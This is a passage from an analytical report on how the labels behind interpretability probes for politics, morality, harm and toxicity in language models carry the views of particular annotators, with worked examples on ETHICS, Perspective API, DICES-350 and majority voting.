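Kim and colleagues can reply that their question was about American politics. They define "political perspective" as, roughly, a position on the American liberal–conservative axis, and they acknowledge that a line may describe less polarised countries poorly. *Persona Perspectives* (2026) similarly justifies studying liberal and conservative viewpoints by describing them as one of the greatest cultural divides in the United States. For such questions, an international scale could be worse, because it might put weight on issues that hardly divide Americans. Roll-call scores also have advantages over annotators' opinions, because they reflect what hundreds of politicians did in public and anyone can recompute them.

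This reply is convincing as long as the probe is used for American politics, and the high correlations for US news outlets support it. It fails if someone uses the same direction to measure "political bias" in general. A dataset's category names can hide this problem. For example, *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) trained probes for steering on 1,280 liberal and 1,280 conservative texts, but in much of Europe, parties called "liberal" favour free markets.

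Someone who wants to monitor political slant in another country could compute roll-call scores for that country's parliament, if it publishes individual votes. But where members nearly always vote with their party, the scores would reveal little about differences within parties.

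## Right and wrong tested across cultures and languages

Labels for right and wrong come from particular people, even if they look less tied to one country than a scale built from votes in the US Congress. Researchers who probe for morality in general often take their labels from ETHICS, a dataset of more than 130,000 English examples covering justice, duties, virtues, well-being and commonsense morality. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) collected the examples for *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*.

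### Who labelled ETHICS

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks, wrote most of the examples. They were English speakers from the United States, Canada and Great Britain who had passed a qualification test. The instructions sometimes named a country. For the well-being examples, workers wrote pairs of events and ranked them by how pleasant they would be for "a typical person from the US".

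The commonsense part has about 21,000 scenarios, all told in the first person. For the 10,000 or so short ones, each worker wrote one scenario in which the narrator does something clearly wrong and one in which the narrator does nothing clearly wrong. Other workers relabelled the scenarios, and Hendrycks and colleagues threw out those with low agreement. They also avoided divisive topics such as mercy killing and capital punishment. The longer scenarios come from a Reddit forum where people describe something they did and other users vote on whether they were in the wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues kept only posts with at least 100 votes and at least 95% agreement, and removed highly political or sexual ones.

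One of the two labels is for clearly wrong acts, and the other is for everything else, from rescuing a child to buying milk. A direction trained on these labels separates wrong acts from the rest, so it need not distinguish admirable acts from ordinary ones.

### How filtering hides disagreement

Hendrycks and colleagues had a good reason to filter out contested examples. They wanted to measure whether language models know widely shared moral judgements, and nobody can mark an answer as correct when people disagree about the question. But a probe trained on the remaining examples learns from a version of morality with very little disagreement in it.

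The Reddit rule shows how this happens. Suppose a community makes up 4% of voters and judges a post differently from all the other voters, who agree with each other. The post passes with 96% agreement and gets the majority's label. If the community makes up 10% of voters, agreement is only 90% and the post is dropped. Either way, the finished dataset doesn't record the community's view.

Hendrycks and colleagues also had Indian annotators label the commonsense test set. Their labels matched the original ones 93.9% of the time, which the researchers take as a sign of some cultural disagreement. Carelessness may explain some of the remaining 6.1%. But the test set had already been filtered, and scenarios that divide people in Britain or America probably divide people in India too, so the 93.9% figure probably overstates agreement on the full set of scenarios. If, for example, the filters had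 removed a fifth of all scenarios, and Indian annotators would have matched the majority label on only half of those, agreement before filtering would have been 0.8 × 0.939 + 0.2 × 0.5, or about 85%.

The researchers set aside about 1,000 contentious Reddit posts to test whether language models fine-tuned on ETHICS as text classifiers were less confident about these posts than about clear-cut ones. The AUROC for the three models was between 56% and 69%, where 50% is chance. These classifiers were not probes, but anyone who trains a probe on the same labels has the same problem, because no training example is labelled "people disagree about this".

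### An ethics direction tested on customs from 75 countries

Ramezani and Xu (2025), in *The discordance between embedded ethics and cultural inference in large language models*, asked whether a direction learned from ETHICS could help explain models' mistakes about other cultures. They trained on 6,658 commonsense scenarios and tested on 1,705. Their main method used the labels directly, unlike contrast-consistent search. They trained a logistic regression on the activation at each scenario's last token, which gives a flat boundary (a hyperplane) between right and wrong.

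They did this for six models from the Llama, Mistral and Gemma families, with 2 to 13 billion parameters, each in a base and an instruction-following version. Accuracy ranged from 0.599 for the base Gemma-2 2B to 0.823 for the instruction-following Llama-3.1 8B. Always guessing the more common label would score 0.512. The accuracies are slightly inflated because the researchers used the test scenarios to pick each model's best layer. Difference in means did worse in all twelve models. On a smaller collection of vignettes from moral psychology, also from English-speaking countries, accuracy ranged from 0.700 to 0.920, with a baseline of 0.579.

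Even the best ETHICS probe is too inaccurate to reveal a cultural difference as small as the one Hendrycks and colleagues measured. If its accuracy against the original labels is 0.823, and those labels agree with Indian annotators' labels at a rate of 0.939, its accuracy against the Indian labels could be anywhere from 0.762 to 0.884. The probe might therefore match the Indian labels better than the labels it was trained on. This calculation treats both figures as if they came from the same scenarios.

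For the cultural test, Ramezani and Xu used 1,818 short stories from NORMAD, a dataset of customs in 75 countries. In one story, Emily visits her friend Nadia and presents a bouquet of flowers with both hands, which is acceptable in Lebanon. The model has to answer whether the behaviour is socially acceptable. The researchers calculated each story's alignment, which is the cosine between its activation and the ethics direction, and correlated it with the model's tendency to give the wrong answer. They measured that tendency as log(p(no)/p(yes)) for the 943 acceptable stories and log(p(yes)/p(no)) for the 875 unacceptable ones.

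| Model | Acceptable stories, instruction-following | Acceptable stories, base | Unacceptable stories, instruction-following | Unacceptable stories, base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 13B | −0.545 | −0.302 | 0.588 | 0.324 |
| Llama-2 7B | −0.286 | −0.295 | −0.053 | 0.019 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | −0.635 | −0.397 | 0.709 | 0.330 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.696 | −0.498 | 0.595 | 0.219 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.024 | −0.095 | −0.067 | −0.017 |
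| Gemma-2 9B | −0.274 | 0.045 | 0.147 | −0.027 |

The two larger Llama models and Mistral tended to answer "no" to stories with low alignment even when the custom was acceptable, and "yes" to stories with high alignment even when it was not. The pattern was stronger in the instruction-following versions. It was weak or absent in Gemma-2, and in Llama-2 7B it held only for acceptable customs. Ramezani and Xu found similar correlations in three models when they computed the direction differently, by searching for a vector that makes the model answer "right" when added and "wrong" when subtracted.

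Acceptable customs from North America and from Europe and Central Asia aligned most with the ethics direction. Those from South Asia, Latin America and Sub-Saharan Africa aligned least, and customs from rich countries aligned more than those from poor ones. The analysis had 11,316 data points, but these were 943 stories repeated for twelve models, and North America included only two countries.

The results are harder to interpret because the stories do not name the country. Ramezani and Xu left it out so that models could not directly infer the culture. As a result, nothing in the story about Emily's flowers indicates that Lebanese customs apply, and a model can only answer by some default standard. The correlations suggest that this default is related to the ethics direction, but they don't show that the model lacks information about Lebanon.

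The direction may also represent something broader than ethics, such as general approval or pleasantness. A direction of that kind could also produce the pattern found in both kinds of story, where higher alignment goes with a "yes". Few people consider it immoral to hand over flowers with one hand, and Yu and colleagues used breaches of convention as non-moral comparison texts when they built their directions for the moral foundations.

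An intervention gives some causal evidence, but it has the same ambiguity. When Ramezani and Xu added the ethics direction to the activations of Llama-2 13B and 7B, the models answered "yes, this is acceptable" for more customs, and their F1 scores rose, by 20% for the smaller model. F1 combines the share of "yes" answers that are correct with the share of acceptable customs that get a "yes". Since 51.9% of the customs are acceptable, answering "yes" every time would give an F1 of 2 × 0.519/(0.519 + 1) = 0.683. The two versions of Llama-2 7B started at 0.466 and 0.559, so answering "yes" more often could improve their scores without any better understanding of culture.

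A second test avoids the problem of the missing country by using 1,227 multiple-choice questions from CulturalBench, each about the customs of a named country. When a model chose a wrong answer, Ramezani and Xu compared how closely that answer and the correct one aligned with the ethics direction. In their example from Poland, the model answered that people smile warmly and maintain eye contact when they meet, but the correct answer was a polite nod without prolonged eye contact. The wrong answers were significantly more aligned with the ethics direction in eight of the twelve models. The largest difference was half a standard deviation, in the instruction-following Llama-2 13B. In two base models, the correct answers were more aligned.

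Ramezani and Xu conclude that how models represent right and wrong partly explains their cultural mistakes, and they warn against judging all norms on a single ethical scale. They acknowledge that their hyperplane comes entirely from Anglocentric data and suggest building others from different cultures' labels. That comparison is needed before the bias can be attributed to the labels. If a direction trained on Japanese labels ranked the stories the same way, the bias would more likely come from the model than from the ETHICS annotators.

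### Models' own answers as labels in GYROval

Another approach is to offer a model two legitimate courses of action and record which one it chooses. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) does this with 224 scenarios on two value axes that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel developed in international survey research. One axis runs from sacred to secular values and the other from obedient to emancipative ones. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the scenarios, and three experts screened them.

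Didenko and colleagues trained probes on four open models, two of them Russian (a-vibe and T-lite). They used 60 scenarios per axis, mostly scenarios on which the models had disagreed. The table gives accuracy on held-out scenarios and, in brackets, the score for always guessing the more common label.

| Model | Obedient–emancipative | Sacred–secular |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 9B | 96.7% (90.0%) | 93.3% (63.3%) |
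| Qwen3 8B | 68.3% (51.7%) | 71.7% (55.0%) |
| a-vibe | 78.3% (55.0%) | 71.7% (51.7%) |
| T-lite | 95.0% (63.3%) | 93.3% (53.3%) |

The labels that the probes predict are almost certainly each model's own answers, although the paper's term, "axis label", could also mean a label set by whoever wrote the scenario. Every model read the same 60 scenarios per axis, so labels set by the writer would give all four models the same baseline. Instead, the baselines on the emancipative axis range from 51.7% to 90.0%. The highest belongs to Gemma, which chose the emancipative option in 86.2% of all scenarios on that axis. Didenko and colleagues also compute their directions from the difference between two "response classes", which suggests that the classes are based on the models' answers.

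The probes therefore predict what a model will choose, like the revealed-preference probes described earlier. They can show that the activations contain information about the choice, but not that the model's idea of emancipation matches any society's. No people have answered the scenarios for comparison.

The probes may be detecting the position of the chosen option rather than a value. The options always appeared in the same order, and the emancipative or secular option came second in 129 (91.5%) of the 141 scenarios where an automatic check of the wording could identify it. A probe that detected only that the model was about to choose the second option would do just as well. Swapping the options in half of the scenarios would show whether a probe's predictions follow the value or the position.

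Adding the directions to the activations reversed between 50% and 100% of the models' choices, but a direction that represented "second option" would do the same. In three of the four models, the effect peaked at or near the embedding layer, where the model has barely begun to combine information from different words. This is evidence against the directions representing a judgement about a whole scenario.

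The accuracies are also imprecise. With 60 scenarios, each one accounts for 1.7 percentage points, so Gemma's lead of 6.7 points over its baseline on the emancipative axis amounts to four scenarios. The researchers chose the best layer using the same accuracy they report.

The axes may not mean the same thing everywhere. Didenko and colleagues cite an analysis by Sokolov, which found that only one component of the survey index behind the emancipative axis is comparable across countries. They also gave eleven models a Russian translation of the scenarios, and the models' scores moved by an average of about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. This suggests that the models answer similarly in both languages, but it doesn't show whether Russians would make the same choices or would describe the options as emancipative and obedient.

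### Harm directions in English and five Indian languages

A similar question arises when directions from different languages are nearly the same. Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, studied Sarvam-30B, an open model for English and the major Indian languages. They used 100 pairs of prompts, each with a malicious request and a similar benign one, in English, Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. For each language, they computed a harm direction as a difference in means.

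At layer 11, the cosine similarity was about 0.95 between the directions for two Indian languages and about 0.90 between those for English and an Indian language. That layer contained relatively little information about the prompt's language. A probe for the language was 40% accurate there, compared with 99.6% at layer 1 and 96% at the last layer (chance was 17%). The harm signal was stronger in English, with a difference between the averages of 37.4, compared with 22 to 25 for the Indian languages.

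These results are good evidence that the model represents the same request similarly in all six languages. However, the prompts are translations of a single set of pairs, and Kompella and Mahajan do not describe any relabelling by speakers of the other languages. A prompt labelled harmful in English therefore keeps that label in Tamil.

With shared labels, the directions can align whatever the labels are. Suppose the activation for text t in language L is the sum of a part for its meaning and a part for the language:

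h(t, L) = m(t) + c(L)

Every harmful and every benign text in language L contains c(L), so it cancels out when one average is subtracted from the other:

w(L) = (average of m over harmful texts) − (average of m over benign texts)

The right-hand side is the same for every language, so all the cosines are 1. They would still be 1 if the labels came from a Tamil speaker with unusual opinions, as long as the same labels applied to every language. Suppose one of the prompts labelled benign asks for a joke about a deity. Even if many Hindi speakers consider such jokes harmful, the Hindi direction doesn't change, because the prompt keeps its benign label.

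Real activations don't split so neatly, and a cosine of 0.90 was not guaranteed. To test how much of that similarity is specific to harm, researchers could swap the labels within a random half of the pairs, using the same half in every language, and recompute the directions. If the cosines stayed near 0.9, the original result would mostly reflect how well the model matches translations in general. If they fell a long way, it would mean that the model represents harm, as the original labels define it, especially consistently across languages.

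### Translating examples and relabelling them

Low similarity between languages is also poor evidence about culture when the labels are shared. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Multilingual Concepts of Human Values in Large Language Models*, translated three parts of ETHICS and four other datasets into 15 languages with Google Translate, keeping the English labels. They computed a direction for each concept in each language. In the 7-billion-parameter version of BLOOMZ, a multilingual model, the directions for the four languages with the least training data (Tamil, Telugu, Swahili and Chichewa) were the least similar to those for other languages. In a version of Llama 2, whose training data was about 90% English, the English directions differed from the rest.

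Differences of moral opinion cannot explain any of this variation, because the labels reflect only one set of opinions. In the Chichewa version of the well-being examples, for instance, the labels still record which of two events an English-speaking worker thought a typical American would find more pleasant.

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that translation "overlooks cultural differences", and say that they study how models represent value concepts across languages. They suggest that their method could also be used to study differences in values, since an English direction might make errors in another language where the two cultures disagree. But these errors can reveal a difference in values only if speakers of the other language supply the labels. If the labels are copied from English, an error only means that the direction failed to reproduce an English speaker's judgement.

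Having speakers of each language label the four texts about injury and disrespect can change the result. Suppose English speakers label them like group X, which counts only injury as a violation, Tamil speakers label them like group Y, which also counts disrespect, and the model gives each text and its translation identical activations. Copying the English labels to the Tamil texts produces the same direction in both languages, with a cosine of 1. Using the Tamil speakers' own labels lowers the cosine to 0.71, even though the model and the texts are the same.

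Researchers can also have people write new examples in their own language. For *JETHICS* (2025), a Japanese dataset with the same categories as ETHICS, workers wrote new sentences, including about 20,000 commonsense examples. These are more likely to reflect situations that matter in Japan. But a low cosine similarity between an ETHICS direction and a JETHICS direction could come from differences in the scenarios, the language or the annotators' judgements. Researchers could keep the scenarios the same by having people in Japan label translated ETHICS scenarios, or English speakers label translated JETHICS scenarios. Both datasets exclude examples on which annotators were split, so the comparison would also need to include contested scenarios.

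## Harm and toxicity labels, and what majority voting removes

Dataset creators usually settle annotators' disagreements about harm and toxicity by majority vote before anyone trains a probe. Some researchers take their labels from an automatic scorer trained on people's ratings, which adds another step between the annotators and the probe.

### Toxicity probes trained on Perspective scores

In *Aligned Probing*, Waldis, Gautam and colleagues (2026) studied how the toxicity of a language model's output relates to what its activations encode. They took their labels from Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that scores a text's toxicity from 0 to 1. Each model continued about 22,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of unfinished texts, 25 times each. Perspective scored both the prompts and the continuations on six attributes: general toxicity, profanity,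 insult, sexually explicit content, identity attack and threat.

Waldis and colleagues averaged each layer's activations separately over the prompt's tokens and the continuation's tokens. They trained a linear probe to predict a Perspective score from one of these averages, and measured success by the correlation between predicted and actual scores. They repeated the training 20 times with different data splits and random seeds. The table gives the highest correlation at any layer, averaged over the six attributes and six base models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

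| Activations from | Score to predict | Highest correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Prompt's toxicity | 0.83 |
| Continuation | Prompt's toxicity | 0.73 |
| Continuation | Continuation's toxicity | 0.72 |
| Prompt | Toxicity of the worst of the 25 continuations | 0.67 |

The activations thus contained more information about the prompt's toxicity than about the output's. Waldis and colleagues also found that models whose continuations carried more information about a toxic prompt's score tended to write less toxic text (a correlation of −0.89). To test whether this information reduces toxicity, they skipped one layer at a time, from layer 2 to layer 10, in the base version of OLMo. The toxicity of the worst continuations rose by an average of 2.0 points, presumably on a scale of 100, and by 6.2 points when layer 7 was skipped. But skipping a layer removes everything it computes, so the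 loss of information about toxicity may not be the only cause.

The researchers also ran control tasks, but these don't test whether the labels are correct. The 0.83 measures agreement with Perspective, which also scored the continuations. If Perspective overrates the toxicity of some dialect, the error enters both the probe's target and the measure of the model's behaviour, so neither can be used to detect it.

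The scorer may also have affected where in the model the researchers found toxicity. The correlations peaked in the first third of the layers, which Waldis and colleagues contrast with earlier work that located toxicity in the upper layers. They also measured how much each attribute depends on single words, using

ζ = (score of the most toxic word on its own) − (score of the whole prompt)

For general toxicity, profanity and sexually explicit content, a single word scored higher on average than the text around it. Early layers represent individual words well. The probes did best at a higher layer for identity attacks, which depend more on context, than for sexually explicit content. With a scorer that relied less on single words, the probes' overall performance might therefore have peaked at a later layer.

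### The annotators behind Perspective

Jigsaw trained Perspective's 2022 model on 38 million records. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) explains that these came from comments sent to the service. Jigsaw translated the comments into several languages and had human annotators label them for toxicity. Most were in English. According to *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), Jigsaw never documented the annotators' demographics or the labelling procedure, so nobody outside Jigsaw can say whose judgement a Perspective score represents.

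More is known about the annotators of an early corpus from Jigsaw and the Wikimedia Foundation, whose collaboration led to Perspective. In *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) had crowd workers label whether each of 115,737 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages was a personal attack. About 4,000 people took part, according to Jigsaw's *Research* page, and at least ten labelled each comment. Workers first had to answer at least seven of ten test questions correctly. Wulczyn and colleagues had written the answers, so the test removed careless workers and perhaps a few with an unusual idea of an attack, but only about 2% of workers in total. Agreement among the rest was 0.45 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

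Jigsaw told users that a toxic comment is a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment that is likely to make people leave a discussion", which requires both conditions. Hartmann and colleagues point out that the annotation scheme let annotators apply the label if either condition held, so a rude remark that would drive nobody away is toxic under the scheme but not under the definition. Waldis and colleagues define toxic text by its tendency to make people leave, but a probe trained on Perspective's scores also learns from comments that annotators found merely rude.

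The link between toxicity and leaving is doubtful. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing toxic posts from people's social media feeds reduced the time they spent there. The same post can repel one reader and engage another, so an annotator predicting whether "people" will leave must decide which people to consider.

Jigsaw also retrained the model without giving users a fixed version to refer to. When other researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts in 2023, about 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way, so the number labelled toxic fell by 49%. Two teams could train probes for the same attribute, on the same prompts and models, and still have different targets if they collected the scores in different years.

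Perspective also made systematic mistakes. In Jigsaw's early tests, it gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". According to Google's *Pinpointing the Bias*, the team had already audited the raters' labels for accuracy, but only a second audit showed that most training comments mentioning race, religion or gender were labelled "toxic". A classifier trained on such data can learn to treat identity terms as signs of toxicity, even if each label is defensible. Later studies found that Perspective flagged African-American English and reclaimed slurs too often. Hartmann and colleagues argue that outsiders can measure these disparities but can't explain them, because the cause could be the annotators, their instructions or the choice of texts.

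According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective will run until 31 December 2026, and Jigsaw will not help users move to another tool. Researchers will still be able to train probes on the Perspective scores that Hartmann and colleagues have published for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, but they will not be able to score new texts with Perspective, such as continuations from a model. The most widely used open alternative, Detoxify, was trained on data that Jigsaw released for three public competitions, so researchers who switch to it will keep much of the same labelling convention.

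### How raters' identities and experiences change toxicity labels

Hartmann and colleagues cite *Annotators with Attitudes* (2022), by Maarten Sap, Swabha Swayamdipta and others, as evidence that annotators' identities and beliefs influence which contested texts count as toxic. Jigsaw's researchers also found that raters' identities made a statistically significant difference to how they labelled comments about identity.

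*Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* found that, with other factors held constant, the odds of rating a comment as toxic were 1.64 times as high for participants who identified as LGBTQ+ as for those who did not. The odds were 0.78 times as high for people who regularly saw others targeted by toxic content, perhaps because they had become used to it. No single characteristic determined how people rated comments.

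If someone in the comparison group has a 50% chance of rating a comment "toxic", an odds ratio of 1.64 raises that chance to 62%, and one of 0.78 lowers it to 44%. Majority voting can turn this fairly small difference between groups of raters into a large difference in the labels of borderline comments. With five raters who judge independently, the chance that at least three choose "toxic" is 72% if each has a 62% chance of doing so, and 39% if each has a 44% chance.

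In the same study, only 50% of participants agreed that a comment was toxic when Perspective scored it as 90% likely to be toxic. A probe that reproduced Perspective's scores perfectly would disagree with participants to the same extent. These results come from people's ratings and a text classifier, not from a probe on activations.

### Working out an annotator's rules from their labels

Evidence that groups differ on average doesn't show which features of a text they disagree about. Asking annotators to explain every label is expensive, and people often can't report accurately how they reached a decision. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) instead fit a simple model to each annotator's labels and read the annotator's apparent rules from it. These annotator policy models use concepts mentioned in a text, not a language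 model's activations.

To build a vocabulary of concepts, Oesterling and colleagues first had GPT-4o list the safety-relevant words and phrases in BeaverTails, a safety dataset of questions and model answers. They removed near-duplicates, grouped the rest and had GPT-4o name each group, so that "bullets" and "gunpowder" became "ammunition". This left 483 concepts. To tag a text, they compared its embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, with the embedding of each concept and kept the closest matches, about ten per text. Each text thus becomes a list of 483 ones and zeros.

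One kind of policy model is a non-negative logistic regression. It predicts the probability that an annotator will call a text unsafe as

p(unsafe) = σ(b + Σⱼ wⱼcⱼ), with every wⱼ ≥ 0

where cⱼ is 1 if concept j is present and 0 otherwise. An ordinary logistic regression can give a concept a negative weight, so that a mention of cooking might count as evidence of safety. Here a concept can only add to the evidence of harm. The constant b comes out negative, and the model predicts "safe" unless enough unsafe concepts are present.

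The other kind consists of rules joined by "or". Each rule is one concept or several joined by "and", and a text is unsafe if any rule applies. In the rules fitted to Qwen3-4B's labels for BeaverTails, the concept "drug consumption methods" was enough for an unsafe label, but in those fitted to GPT-4o's labels, it had to appear with either "substances" or "death and mortality". A probe trained on Qwen3-4B's labels would therefore have more texts about taking drugs among its positive examples than one trained on GPT-4o's.

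Oesterling and colleagues tested the method on five model annotators, two from OpenAI's GPT-4o family and three from the Qwen family. The models labelled texts as "safe" or "unsafe" without a definition of either word. On the BeaverTails texts about drugs and weapons, pairs of annotators disagreed on 10% to 20% of items. They split almost evenly on one text, a question about how to make a floor slippery with an answer that suggested water or floor wax. The researchers estimate that 3,000 to 6,000 labels could change if people relabelled BeaverTails, and they expect people to disagree more than language models do.

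The policy models predicted these annotators' labels moderately well. The regression matched its annotator on 73% to 82% of held-out texts from BeaverTails, so the paper's headline figure of more than 80% holds for three of the five annotators. The rules for Qwen3-4B identified only 47% of the texts that Qwen3-4B had labelled unsafe. Pairs of annotators agreed on 80% to 90% of items, so another annotator's labels often predicted an annotator's judgement better than the policy model fitted to it. Small differences between two policy models may therefore be errors of fit.

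The method can recover a large, known difference between annotators. Oesterling and colleagues created two synthetic annotators by instructing GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe ("Alice") or drugs as safe ("Bob"). Alice's policy model did not rely on weapons, and Bob's did not rely on drugs. Every concept unique to Alice's model concerned drugs, and every concept unique to Bob's concerned weapons. However, few real annotators disagree so starkly or about subjects so easy to tell apart.

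In a further test, GPT-4o edited unsafe texts to remove the concepts that a policy model had relied on. In most cases, annotators changed their labels as the policy model predicted. Some edits only added a note that the text was fictional, so a changed label did not always mean that the dangerous content was gone.

### Three sources of disagreement in DICES-350

Oesterling and colleagues then used human ratings from DICES-350, a set of 350 conversations between users and a chatbot that Lora Aroyo, Alex Taylor and colleagues published in 2023. All 123 annotators rated every conversation, for 43,050 ratings in total. The users often tried to provoke the chatbot, but the annotators had to judge only whether its reply was safe. Safety experts also labelled each conversation.

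The 483 concepts from BeaverTails were not enough, because annotators might object to the chatbot's behaviour as well as to the subject. The researchers built a new list that included behaviours such as "model: asks a follow-up question", and used a small Qwen model to label which concepts applied. They wanted the concepts to record facts and leave interpretation to the annotators, but some, such as "model: kind and empathetic" and "manipulative or coordinated misinformation", still require interpretation. The rules therefore depend on what Qwen labelled as kind or manipulative.

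Comparing each annotator's rules with rules fitted to the experts' labels, and then comparing demographic groups, Oesterling and colleagues identified three sources of disagreement.

| Source | Example | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|
| Task errors | Annotators marked a safe reply as unsafe because the user had written something harmful | Better training and quality control |
| Unclear policy | Annotators disagreed about whether a chatbot may change the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user | Clearer guidelines |
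| Differing values | A user claimed that the Earth is flat. The chatbot answered kindly and moved on to Mount Everest, which Millennials considered unsafe more often than older annotators | Deliberation about whose views to include |

The distinction is useful because a majority vote treats all three the same way. Outvoting a third of the annotators improves the label if they misread the task, but it discards an opinion if they have a different view of how a chatbot should respond to someone who believes something false.

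But one cannot tell the source of a disagreement from the labels alone. In the examples of both unclear policy and differing values, annotators object to a chatbot that changes the subject. Oesterling and colleagues attribute the disagreement to a gap in the guidelines when individual annotators depart from the experts, and to a difference in values when two age groups disagree. They acknowledge that the boundary between the two is often blurry, since any clarification of a policy favours someone's values, and that their models show what annotators disagree about but not why. Deciding between the two explanations would require asking the annotators, or clarifying the guidelines and seeing whether the disagreement goes away.

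To compare groups, the researchers fitted rules to the majority vote within each group. They then checked whether the rules unique to one group account for its distinctive judgements. For groups A and B, let A = 1 mean that group A's majority called a conversation unsafe and B = 0 that group B's majority called it safe. The unique rule contribution is

URC(A, B) = (number of conversations with A = 1 and B = 0 where a rule unique to A applies and no shared rule does) / (number of conversations with A = 1 and B = 0)

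If group A alone objects to 20 conversations, and its unique rules account for 12 of them without any shared rule, the contribution is 12/20, or 0.6. A value of 1 would mean that the unique rules account for all 20.

The formula ignores conversations on which the groups agree. A broad rule that also applied to many of those could still score well, so a high score doesn't prove that a rule picks out the disagreement. Fitting the rules to the group's labels discourages very broad ones, because they would make too many errors. Rules can also be too narrow. The rule behind the flat-Earth example combines three concepts, so it may apply to very few of the 350 conversations.

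Oesterling and colleagues warn against concluding from their results that age, gender, education or ethnicity causes anyone to judge safety in a particular way. They also say that nobody should use group results to predict an individual's decisions. People belong to several groups at once, and the patterns for those groups can contradict each other.

### Judgements lost in the vote

The researchers next compared each group's rules with rules fitted to the majority vote of all 123 annotators. Most groups had rules that identified replies the group considered unsafe but the majority labelled safe. A classifier trained on the majority labels could not learn that some groups objected to these replies. The rules unique to a group captured fewer of these objections for Generation Z, women, white annotators and people with a college degree. Each was the largest group in its category and so had the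 most influence on the overall vote.

Majority voting can easily cause this loss. With 123 annotators, a majority is 62. Suppose a group of 25 unanimously considers a reply unsafe. The reply gets that label only if at least 37 of the other 98 annotators (38%) agree. If only 36 agree, the label is "safe", and nothing in it shows that one group was unanimous.

These counts cover only cases where a group sees harm and the majority doesn't. The reverse also happens, for example when most annotators take offence at a dialect or a reclaimed slur that its own speakers consider harmless. Finding those cases would require looking for rules that the majority has and the group lacks. Oesterling and colleagues suggest adding the unique rules of underrepresented groups to the majority's rules, so that a warning from any group counts. That would recover missed harms, but it could only increase the number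 of harmless texts flagged.

A majority vote also discards the size of the majority, even when no identifiable group is outvoted. Wulczyn and colleagues trained the same text classifiers twice, once on majority labels and once on the share of annotators who judged a comment to be an attack. On held-out comments, the correlation between their best classifier's scores and that share was 0.59 with majority labels and 0.68 with shares. Training on shares even made that classifier slightly better at predicting the majority label, raising its AUROC from 0.959 to 0.966. The other three classifiers also improved on both measures.

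### What a harm probe would inherit

None of these experiments on annotators involved a probe. What follows is an inference from how probes learn. Suppose that a researcher computes a harm direction as a difference in means, using majority labels. Among the texts labelled harmless, a share f are contested, meaning that a minority considered them harmful. Write c for the average activation of the contested texts and s for that of the other harmless ones. The average of all the negative examples is then

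μ₋ = (1 − f)s + fc

and the direction is

w = μ₊ − μ₋ = (μ₊ − s) − f(c − s)

The first part, μ₊ − s, is the direction the researcher would get by leaving out the contested texts. The second part pushes the direction away from whatever distinguishes the contested texts from uncontroversially harmless ones. The features that worried the minority therefore count, to some extent, as evidence that a text is safe, rather than having no effect.

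For example, an activation might have two entries, the first representing open threats, which everyone considers harmful, and the second representing condescension, which only a minority considers harmful. If the harmful examples are at (1, 0), and the negative examples are one-fifth contested texts at (0, 1) and four-fifths other harmless texts at (0, 0), the direction is (1, −0.2). A condescending text then scores −0.2, lower than the 0 that a text with neither feature scores. The effect would be harder to predict if condescending texts often contained threats as well.

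Why annotators disagree affects what the probe learns. If many annotators rate the whole conversation when they should rate only the reply, a probe for unsafe replies will partly detect harmful questions. If the guidelines don't say whether a chatbot may change the subject, the probe learns the majority's reading. When groups differ in their values, it mostly learns the largest group's view. Labels from Perspective would add that scorer's errors, such as its tendency to treat identity terms as toxic.

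DICES-350 would allow a direct test. A researcher could record a language model's activations for the 350 conversations, then train one probe on the overall majority vote and another on the majority vote within a single group of annotators. The researcher could then compare the probes on held-out conversations that the two votes label differently. There may be few such conversations, so the researcher would also need to measure how much the probes differ when a random set of annotators replaces the group.

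## Measuring disagreement among annotators and keeping it in the labels

Dataset creators can keep the disagreement that a majority vote removes, but the usual statistics measure only how much annotators disagree, not why.

### Krippendorff's alpha

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of texts to which two annotators give the same label. It can look high because one label is rare. Suppose two annotators label 100 texts as disrespectful or not. They both label 5 texts disrespectful and 85 not disrespectful, and they differ on the other 10. Their raw agreement is 90%, but they agree on only 5 of the 15 texts that at least one of them labelled disrespectful.

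Krippendorff's alpha corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement, the share of pairs of labels on the same text that differ. Dₑ is the share that would differ among pairs drawn at random from all the labels in the dataset. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance agreement and negative for below-chance agreement.

In the example, Dₒ is 10/100, or 0.10. The two annotators gave 200 labels, of which 20 are yes and 180 are no. The chance that two labels drawn from this pool differ is

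Dₑ = 2 × 20 × 180/(200 × 199) = 0.181

so α = 1 − 0.10/0.181 = 0.45. If the annotators had both said yes to 45 texts and no to 45, again differing on 10, raw agreement would still be 90%, but Dₑ would be 0.503 and alpha would be 0.80.

Alpha doesn't depend on which annotator gave which label. It is 0.45 if the second annotator said yes to all ten contested texts, and also if each annotator said yes to five of them. The first pattern suggests that the second annotator has a broader idea of disrespect. If the two were equally careless, all ten disagreements would go in the same direction only about once in 500 times. But the second annotator might instead have misread the instructions in the same way every time, and alpha is the same for a consistent mistake as for a different value.

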